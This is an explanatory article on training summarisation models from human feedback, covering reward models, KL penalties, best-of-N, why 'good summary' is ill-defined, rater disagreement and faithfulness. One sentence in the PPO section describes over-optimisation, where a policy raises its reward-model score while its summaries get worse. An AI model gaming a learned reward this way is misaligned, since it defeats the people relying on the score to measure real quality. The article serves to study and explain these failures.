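# Ill-defined targets in human feedback: judging whether a summary is good

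## How models are trained on people's judgements of summaries

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's opinions of what it writes. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Summarisation is such a problem. A reader who has the article can usually pick the better of two summaries, but there is no agreed rule for making every such choice.

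Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained summarising models this way in 2019 and again, on a larger scale, in 2020. The second study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), is the main example below.

### Imitation and word overlap

The older way to train a summariser was to have it imitate human-written summaries, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Researchers took a dataset of texts, each with a reference summary written by a person, and adjusted the model to raise the probability it gave to each reference. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also rewards the model for reproducing bad references as well as good ones.

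Bad references are not rare. CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used dataset, pairs news articles with the "highlights" from the news sites. Raters, whom the researchers paid to judge summaries, preferred the first three sentences of the article to these highlights. The researchers then looked at the 20 of 143 cases where this preference was strongest. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would make both kinds of error.

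To measure progress without human judges, the field mostly used ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If the reference is "the dog bit the postman", the summary "the postman bit the dog" matches all five words and three of the four pairs, even though it reverses who bit whom. "Dog attacks mail carrier" is accurate but shares only one word with the reference.

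ROUGE is a measurable proxy for quality, and training hard on it can produce summaries that people rate poorly. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model directly on ROUGE and asked people to rate its summaries of 100 news articles alongside those of other models. The ROUGE-trained model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were rated the least readable. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, instead learned a score from human ratings and trained a model on it. Raters preferred that model's summaries to those of two rival systems, and the rival with the highest ROUGE score came last.

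ROUGE also becomes less useful as models improve. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their imitation models, ROUGE scored the raters' choice higher about 57% of the time. For pairs from their feedback-trained model, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. *References Matter* (2025) reports weak or no correlation between reference-based metrics and human judgement of single summaries, and lower correlation for large language models than for older systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, found that studies of automatic metrics often report no correlation or inconsistent results. These weaknesses make it appealing to ask people directly.

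### The Reddit task

People who write a long post on Reddit often add a line or two headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Researchers can use the post as the text to summarise and the writer's own TL;DR as a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues filtered a dataset of about 3 million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose TL;DR was 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The researchers chose Reddit over news because copying the top of a news article makes a strong summary, while simple copying does poorly on Reddit posts.

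In one of their examples, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date. He met the girl at a festival, and tomorrow they will cycle half an hour to the beach. His own TL;DR mentions three years in a relationship and that he is terrified. The imitation model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. The feedback-trained model's summary mentions the cycling and his nerves but not the girl. All three summaries include the beach and the request for advice, but each omits something that another includes.

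### Collecting comparisons

The researchers first fine-tuned a language model to imitate the TL;DRs. This model was the starting point for the policy, the usual name for the model being trained to write the summaries. They then carried out three steps, which they could repeat as the policy improved.

In the first step, raters compared two summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the current policy, the imitation model, the original TL;DRs and various baselines. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, most of them judged by a single rater.

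Raters compare summaries instead of marking them out of ten because comparing is easier. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the forerunner of the 2020 study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Statistical methods are then used to recover a scale from the comparisons.

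### The reward model

The second step turns those choices into a score. The researchers took the imitation model and added an output layer that produces a single number for a post and a summary. They then trained it to predict the raters' choices, which makes it a reward model. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

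Here $x$ is the post, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries. The label $i$ is 0 or 1 and records which one the rater picked, so $y_i$ is the chosen summary and $y_{1-i}$ the rejected one. The reward model gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $E$ means the average over it. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural.

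Behind the loss is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from their results. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big)$$

If two summaries' scores differ by 1, the model predicts that a rater will pick the higher-scoring one with probability $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The probability is 50% for a difference of 0 and 88% for a difference of 2. When the difference is 1 and the rater picks the higher-scoring summary, the comparison adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss before averaging. If the rater picks the other one, it adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce these losses, the largest of which come from choices the model considered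 unlikely.

The scores have no natural zero. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that comparisons can identify only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, at the average score of the reference summaries. The scores also don't show why raters disagree. A 73% preference could mean that every rater leans slightly one way, or that 73% of raters are certain and the other 27% are equally certain of the opposite. With one rater per comparison, the loss treats both cases alike.

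### Training the policy

In the third step the policy writes a summary of a post, receives a reward for the whole text, and shifts its probabilities towards summaries that earn more. The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes the shifts in small, controlled steps. Each run took a million summaries. The reward is not simply the reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

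$R$ is the full reward, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, as before. $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original imitation model, trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), writes the same summary. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for diverging from that model.

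The average of the log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, and the final KL divergence was 18 nats for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats for the one with 6.7 billion. The average penalties were therefore 0.9 and 0.7, somewhat less than the score difference of 1 in the example above. Over a summary of 48 tokens, 14 nats is 0.29 nats per token, which means that each token the policy writes is, on average, about a third more likely than it was under the imitation model. Over the whole summary, this compounds to a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million.

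Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because its scores mean little for other kinds. If the policy moves too far from that kind, the summaries get worse while their scores rise, which is called over-optimisation.

The method has changed less than one might expect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the Reddit experiment, explains that DPO replaces the score in the pairwise loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$ and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. According to Lambert, most preference training still uses Bradley-Terry reward models. Preference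 training is now one of several stages, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Summaries have no answer key, so models still learn to write them from preferences.

### Best-of-N

Researchers can use a reward model without any further training by drawing $N$ summaries from the imitation model, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-$N$, takes $N$ times as much computation per summary, but it is simple, and researchers often use it to test which kinds of summary actually score highly.

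Best-of-$N$ also moves the output away from the starting model, and the usual formula for the distance is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

We can derive the formula by ranking every summary the model could write by score and defining $u$ as the fraction of the model's output that a summary beats. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ draws falls below a given $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$, so the density for the best draw is $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over best draws, which is $\log N$ plus $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That last average is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

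For $N = 16$ this gives $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.8$ nats. The divergence grows slowly with $N$, to 3.2 nats at 64 draws and 5.2 at 512, and reaching the 14 nats of the larger PPO policy would take more than 3 million draws. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but PPO needed a larger divergence to reach that reward, so its larger divergence doesn't make it the better optimiser.

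The formula is an upper bound, though many researchers have assumed it is an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-$N$ can always choose the good output, which puts it $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats from the original model. The formula gives 1.8 nats at $N = 16$ and keeps growing with $N$. The gap between the formula and the true value is small when the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice in $N$ draws, which should hold for summaries of several dozen tokens and moderate $N$.

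### The missing definition

None of these formulas defines a good summary. The imitation loss uses the TL;DRs that Reddit users wrote, and the pairwise loss uses $i$, the rater's choice. The full reward combines the learned score with a penalty for distance from the starting model, while best-of-$N$ uses the learned score alone. The same code would have trained a model to write rhyming summaries if the raters had preferred them.

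The raters' instructions describe a good summary "roughly speaking" and leave them to work out in practice how to weigh its qualities. The raters were standing in for the researchers, as Stiennon and colleagues define their true task as producing summaries under 48 tokens long that are as good as possible, "according to our judgments". They judge a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. This criterion narrows the definition, but a judge must still decide which parts of the post the summary needs to convey. The token limit is the only part of the definition that a computer could check. Ziegler and colleagues had already conceded that their comparisons lack "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two outputs are similar.

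Stiennon and colleagues begin their paper by calling summarisation a subjective task in which it is "difficult to quantify summary quality without human judgments". Near the end, they write that deciding what makes a good summary is "fairly straightforward" compared with tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. OpenAI makes both points in its announcement of the work, and warns that the method can optimise for a well-defined notion of the desired behaviour but cannot determine what that behaviour should be. Although the researchers treated summary quality as the easier case, they agreed with one another 73% of the time when they compared summaries from one of their imitation models.

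## What makes a target ill-defined

A target is ill-defined when no agreed rule settles, in every case, which of two outputs is better. Disagreement among raters is weak evidence of this, although people usually rely on it, because raters can disagree about a well-defined target when one of them misreads a sentence. The OpenAI researchers disagreed with one another on 27% of pairs, but that figure alone doesn't show why.

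Raters can disagree about which of two summaries is better for at least seven reasons: a rater makes a mistake, people interpret a word in the criteria differently, nobody has stated the summary's purpose, there are several criteria but no fixed way to weigh them against each other, a summary is a borderline case of a single criterion, raters form a preference only when asked for one, or neither summary is better even though the two are not equally good. More labels, clearer instructions and discussion will each fix some of these problems but not others.

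### Three summaries of a drug trial

Suppose three writers summarise a report on a trial of a new migraine drug. Over twelve weeks, people who took the drug had a quarter fewer attacks than people who took a placebo, and one in ten of those on the drug had dizzy spells.

- Summary A is one accurate sentence about the fall in attacks. It omits the dizziness.
- Summary B is complete and runs to a full page.
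- Summary C is the most fluent, but it says that the drug "stops migraines", which overstates the result.

The readers are a patient deciding whether to take the drug, an investor deciding whether to buy shares in its maker, and a regulator deciding whether to approve the drug for sale.

### Slips, wording and purpose

A tired rater may pick C over A because they missed that the attacks only became less frequent, but they would pick A if shown the pair again. If raters make such mistakes independently, collecting more labels solves the problem. Suppose these mistakes were the only reason the OpenAI researchers agreed just 73% of the time, and that everyone was equally likely to make one on every pair. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance $p$ that one judge is right satisfies $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$, which gives $p \approx 0.84$. A majority of three such judges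 would be right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%.

More labels don't help when raters read the criterion differently. If asked whether A is accurate, a rater who takes the word to mean "free of false statements" will say yes, while one who takes it to mean "leaves the reader with a correct picture" will mark A down for leaving out the dizziness. A hundred more raters would show only how common each reading is. Clearer wording helps here, because an ambiguous word has several established meanings and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, a speaker can declare which one they meant.

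Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They point out that asking a rater the same question twice won't reveal this disagreement, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Detecting it requires interviews, or statistical checks on whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

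People can also seem to disagree when the question doesn't say what the summary is for. The patient wants B, the only summary that mentions the dizziness. The investor has fifty trials to get through and wants A. But the investor can agree that B is better for a patient, so the disagreement disappears once the reader is specified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, philosophers often treat comparison as a relation between two items and the respect in which someone compares them. Some argue that "better" makes no sense until that respect is fixed, though in conversation the context usually fixes it.

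### Criteria with no exchange rate

A target can be ill-defined even when the summary's purpose is fixed, such as helping a patient decide. Summary B tells her about the dizziness, but summary A is short enough that she will finish it. An instruction to be "complete and concise" doesn't specify how many extra sentences a warning about dizziness justifies. The designers can choose how to trade completeness against length, and discussion may bring the raters closer to agreement. Collecting more labels only shows the average tradeoff made by the raters they hired.

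A single rater can feel this conflict too. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who holds several priorities, each with its own authority, and distinguish two states in which the person cannot answer decisively. In conflict, strong priorities pull in opposite directions, as when a runaway trolley will kill either the person's mother or a thousand strangers. In indifference, no priority favors either option, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the person has to answer anyway, both states produce a choice that looks ordinary.

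What a forced answer does to the data depends on how the person gets out of the conflict. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suppose that the person adds up two values, here coverage $\nu_1$ and brevity $\nu_2$, as

$$w\,\nu_1 + (1-w)\,\nu_2$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and varies a little around its usual value from one comparison to the next. If one summary has more coverage and is also briefer, the choice is the same whatever the value of $w$. If B has more coverage and A is briefer, a small shift in $w$ can reverse the choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person's choices look like those of someone with a single scale of quality and noisy judgement, and that the apparent noise is greatest where the two values conflict. A Bradley-Terry reward model would treat the conflict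 as random error.

The result depends on the weight drifting. A rater who always picks the shorter summary when torn would look perfectly consistent, even though they are following a habit and also have no set rate for trading one quality against another. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve indecision by fixed rules, by bias and at random. A learner that didn't account for this lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others.

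Some priorities apply to a whole set of summaries rather than to single pairs. A medical publisher might want its summaries, taken together, to mention harms about as often as benefits. Whether A is acceptable then depends on the publisher's other summaries, which a rater comparing A and B cannot see. Flanigan and Si prove that for the most extreme priorities of this kind, no collection of separate pairwise choices can reveal even that a person holds them, though asking people directly for their priorities might.

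### Borderline cases

Even a single criterion with an agreed meaning and a stated purpose can leave some cases undecided. "Stops migraines" clearly overstates a fall of a quarter, but it is less clear whether a milder version of C, saying the drug "greatly reduces" migraines, would too.

In everyday speech, "vague" means unspecific. Eklund (2013), in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, gives the example of answering "in some bar" when asked where Holger is. The speaker can fix that by naming the bar. Philosophers use the word for terms with borderline cases, which no further inquiry can settle. A designer could rule that "greatly" starts at 30%, but that would replace the original question with a different one that uses the same word.

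The sorites paradox shows how a word like "great" can make a target ill-defined. A 90% fall in attacks is a great reduction. If a fall of some percentage is great, a fall one point smaller surely is too. But applying that step 89 times makes a 1% fall a great reduction, which is absurd. The step must therefore fail at some percentage, but nobody can say which.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) matches each of three philosophical accounts of vagueness to an approach to designing AI systems.

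On the first account, epistemicism, a vague word has a sharp boundary, but people don't know where it is. Perhaps "greatly" starts at exactly 31%. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with preference learning, in which designers treat what people want as a fact they can uncover by observing enough choices. They object that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and that people may not want to be observed. The usual objection to epistemicism is that such a rough word is very unlikely to have such an exact threshold. Its defenders answer that a word can have a boundary that no speaker chose.

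The match with preference learning is also less close than it seems. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, holds that people cannot know where the boundary is, because anyone judging a case right beside it would be correct only by luck. If he is right, there is a fact about where "greatly" begins to apply, but we couldn't locate it even with a million labels.

A second account attributes the vagueness to language, since nobody ever settled what counts as "greatly". In the version that Dobbe and colleagues use, a word is as definite as its community's agreement about it, so neurologists and journalists could draw different lines without either group being wrong. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many competing definitions of "fair". They object that, under this view, whoever writes the definition makes the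 hard decision.

The most respected theory of this type is supervaluationism, on which a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. Every way of making "greatly" precise puts the cut-off somewhere, so the theory has the awkward consequence that "some exact percentage is the cut-off" is true, even though this isn't true of any particular percentage. Supporters say they don't mean that there is a sharp cut-off, but critics find it unclear what they do mean.

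According to the third account, the indeterminacy is in the world, so it would remain even if people knew every fact and defined every word precisely. Dobbe and colleagues connect this account with value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can capture everything people value, and with the practice of refusing a system outright. They note that it is unclear how refusal alone leads to anything better.

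The best-known objection to the idea that things themselves can be indefinite is a short proof that Gareth Evans published in 1978. Suppose it is indefinite whether $a$ is the same thing as $b$, and that the indefiniteness comes from the things themselves, not their names. $a$ is definitely identical to $a$. If $a$ is $b$, then whatever holds of $a$ holds of $b$, so $b$ is also definitely identical to $a$, and the matter was never indefinite. Some logicians reject the inferences this proof needs. The proof is also about whether two things are one and the same, so it doesn't directly apply to whether a summary is good.

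The three accounts have much the same practical consequences for anyone collecting labels. Another thousand judgements would show how people use "greatly" but would not settle whether it applies to the milder C. The accounts differ over what a designer does in setting a threshold of 30%. An epistemicist thinks the designer is guessing at a fact, while supporters of the other two accounts think the designer is making a decision.

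People can also mistake clear cases for borderline ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which may sound unanswerable but can be answered by tracing down from the rib cage. Similarly, a rater who hasn't read the trial report may think that whether C overstates the trial is a matter of opinion. The report's figures show whether "stops migraines" is an overstatement, even if they don't show whether "greatly reduces" is.

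### Preferences that the question creates

A rater who reads summary B first may find summary A too sparse, but the same rater might have found B too wordy after reading A first. Either judgement would be sincere, but the rater would have formed it only when asked.

Behavioural scientists have studied such effects for decades, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF researchers have mostly ignored the findings. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask whether raters' responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They sort responses into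 four types and apply the scheme to 44 cases in which a rater contradicted themselves.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve how the question is asked; interpret with caution | 14 |
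| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it | 1 |

The cases come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That counts as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

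The 44 cases are a small sample that the researchers selected for inconsistency, so the table does not show that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. But they distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by whether the content gives a person anything to have a preference about, so part of that finding follows from the definition. The data are also scores, and people find it harder to score consistently than to compare. Someone who can't decide between 10 and 100 for a greeting might still reliably prefer it to an insult.

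Carelessness doesn't obviously explain raters' inconsistencies, which Ghafouri and colleagues say persist among raters who pass attention checks. A better objection is that statistical models of choice already allow for inconsistent choices. On this view, a rater who picks A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they worry that these models cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to the wording or order of the options.

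They also concede that preference data should be valid when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons "involving clear quality differences" plausibly qualify, they write. For example, if the alternative to A summarized a different trial, raters wouldn't need to construct a preference.

When two summaries are close in quality, collecting more labels in the same way only averages judgements that were shaped by what the setting made prominent. Varying the wording and the order shows which preferences stay the same. Discussion may leave raters with firm views, but it will have partly created those views. This is a problem if the designers thought they were measuring views the raters already held, rather than asking for considered judgements.

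### Neither better nor equal

Suppose the patient has read A and B carefully, knows what she wants from them, and thinks neither is better. It would be natural to call them equally good. The small-improvement argument is a way to test that. Fix a clumsy phrase in A and call the result A+. Then:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

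If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. In a real tie, a small improvement decides the choice. If two summaries differ only in a trivial choice of synonym, fixing a clumsy phrase in one makes it the better summary. Such a small change doesn't settle the patient's choice between A and B, because her difficulty was in weighing brevity against coverage.

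Philosophers call such items incommensurable. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better would not settle the choice. Versions of the argument about preferences go back to the 1950s.

The patient might be unable to rank the summaries even if she knew how the dizziness would affect her. The simplest objection is that she lacks only this knowledge. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that even if the student could foresee both outcomes perfectly, he would still not know how to weigh them, and most philosophers working on the subject agree.

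The objection from vagueness is harder to answer. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "greatly" does, and A against B may be one of them. If so, one of the ordinary relations holds between A and B, but it is indeterminate which. The first and third premises are then neither true nor false, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, but he relies on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples. The more modest objection doesn't depend on his argument. It is also simpler, since everyone already accepts that words are vague.

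Ruth Chang accepts the argument but denies that it shows the two items cannot be compared. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Her supporting argument is about artists, but it can be applied to summaries. Suppose A is made slightly worse, again and again, until it is so badly written that B is clearly better. That last version is comparable with B. She argues that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the version before it is also comparable with B, and so on back to A. But this reasoning has the same form as the sorites argument for calling a 1% reduction great, whose small steps could not be trusted.

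Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's idea from one person to groups of stakeholders, but this conflates two situations. The investor who prefers A and the regulator who prefers B each have a clear ranking, and the small-improvement test shows nothing unusual in either. They have a conflict of interests, which can be settled by stating a purpose or by bargaining. In parity, a single judge with a single purpose still can't rank the pair.

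If some pairs of summaries really are incommensurable, neither summary in such a pair is better, and more labelling won't change that. Clearer wording and a stated purpose can reduce the number of these pairs, but the patient already had both. She may come to prefer B after deliberating, but on the account that Wang and Chang share, she would have formed that preference without learning any new fact.

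### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice records only "A" or "B". Wang describes someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or talked themselves into a preference. The booking is the same in all three cases. Wang argues that choices alone cannot distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

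Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a precise result of this sort. For a given pair they define three quantities. The overall lean, $\mu$, runs from $-1$ to $1$ and fixes the share of raters who choose A, which is $(1+\mu)/2$. The persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance between raters in how far each one leans. The last, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it, and which the rater instead settles with the equivalent of a fair coin. Anonymous forced choices reveal $\mu$. About the other two they reveal only that

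$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

Suppose 73% of raters choose A over B, so that $\mu = 0.46$. If every rater leans mildly towards A, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both 0. If the raters form two camps with fixed preferences, $\tau \approx 0.79$. $\alpha$ could also be as high as 0.54, in which case 46% of responses express a preference, all for A, and the other 54% are coin tosses that add 27 points to each side. We can't tell from the votes which of these cases is true, however many votes we collect.

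Asking the same rater twice helps distinguish a mild lean shared by all raters from a split between camps with fixed opinions. With a 73% split, two different raters disagree with probability $2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 39\%$. One rater asked twice will also contradict themselves 39% of the time if everyone has the same lean, but never if raters belong to fixed camps. In general, disagreement between raters exceeds disagreement within raters by exactly $\tau/2$. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which fails if raters remember what they said.

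Repetition therefore separates momentary errors from stable differences, but it cannot show what the stable differences reflect. Saravanan and colleagues note that $\tau$ may reflect lasting values, but could equally reflect a different rubric or a different understanding of the task.

Designers can measure $\alpha$ only if they let raters decline to choose. But a rater who declines might mean that the summaries are tied, that they are incomparable, or that the question is too hard. Wang doubts that a separate "incommensurable" button would help, since few raters could reliably tell that state from indifference or uncertainty. Raters may not need to make that distinction, since in Flanigan and Si's simulations a single "can't decide" option, covering both conflict and indifference, could considerably reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn a person's preferences.

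With a single rater for most pairs, OpenAI's Reddit comparisons usually don't show whether a second person would have chosen differently, let alone why.

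## Faithfulness: does the summary say only what the source supports?

Faithfulness looks easier to define than the other criteria for a good summary. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. A rater can check this against the source, apparently without knowing who will read the summary or why. Of the three summaries of the migraine trial, C fails because it overstates the result. A passes even though it omits the dizziness, because the definition covers only what a summary includes. Sentences copied from the report would also pass, so copying is an easy way to be faithful.

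Raters still disagree about faithfulness. Researchers have given them different definitions, and under any definition raters must partly judge for themselves what a source supports.

### Faithful, factual and accurate

A claim is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not it appears in the source. If the trial report misprints the dose, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but not factual. If a summary adds that migraines are more common in women, which the report doesn't mention, the addition is factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful to the passage, and researchers would call the claim a hallucination.

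In 2020, OpenAI's raters scored summaries of posts from 1 to 7 on accuracy, which is close to faithfulness. A summary could score at most 5 if it contained anything, however small, that the post did not mention or that contradicted the post. One substantial statement of this kind lowered the score to 4, and a completely wrong summary scored 1. To score 7, a summary also had to be free of misleading implications.

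This scale is stricter than the plain definition, because a statement can follow from a post that never mentions it, and true statements can create a false impression. The raters had separate instructions for comparing summaries, the task that produced the reward model's training data. Those instructions defined accuracy as containing the same information as the post. Taken literally, that makes any omission an inaccuracy, so summary A of the migraine trial would fail.

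### Hard cases

Suppose a news story refers to "President Biden" and the summary to "Joe Biden". The first name is correct but isn't in the source, so OpenAI's scale would cap the score at 5. Bao and colleagues call such additions benign because common knowledge supports them, even though the source doesn't, and readers don't mind them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) let raters use outside references to check general knowledge that the source takes for granted, so they could give the summary full marks for faithfulness.

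Raters who follow the same rules must still decide what counts as common knowledge. Bao and colleagues list as benign a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film, although the passage mentioned only its directors and screenwriters. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020, and a summary called them cases of "the disease". This was labelled a clear and unwanted hallucination because nobody could infer it with certainty, though many readers who remember early 2020 would disagree.

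A summary can also include inferences from the source. The definition in *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) accepts whatever the source directly states, heavily implies or logically entails. "Heavily" has borderline cases, just as "greatly" does. In one example from Bao and colleagues, a university has students from 90 countries, 23% of its students belong to minorities, and the summary calls the student body diverse. They consider this a reasonable inference but still a benign hallucination, because the passage doesn't assess diversity. In another example, a train that was two hours and 45 minutes late is described as "almost 3 hours" late. They label that questionable, a category for cases on which people may differ.

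A summary can also keep a finding but drop the hedge. Sometimes the error is obvious, as when "the Earth was believed flat" becomes "the Earth was flat". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, which a model's paraphrase presented as the explanation.

Raters agree much less about smaller changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to read pairs of texts, an original and a rewrite, and say which expressed more certainty. Agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Readers seem to differ over how much confidence ordinary words express, for instance whether "discovered" is stronger than "found".

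Belem and colleagues then used a language model as the judge, after checking that its answers tracked the average human view better than a typical rater's did. When five models paraphrased single scientific findings, the judge detected a change in certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. Across the study's tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. These rates include slight changes and would be lower if the judge ignored them. Explicitly telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

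Models also extend findings from the people studied to everyone. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One of these texts reported a trial in which weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

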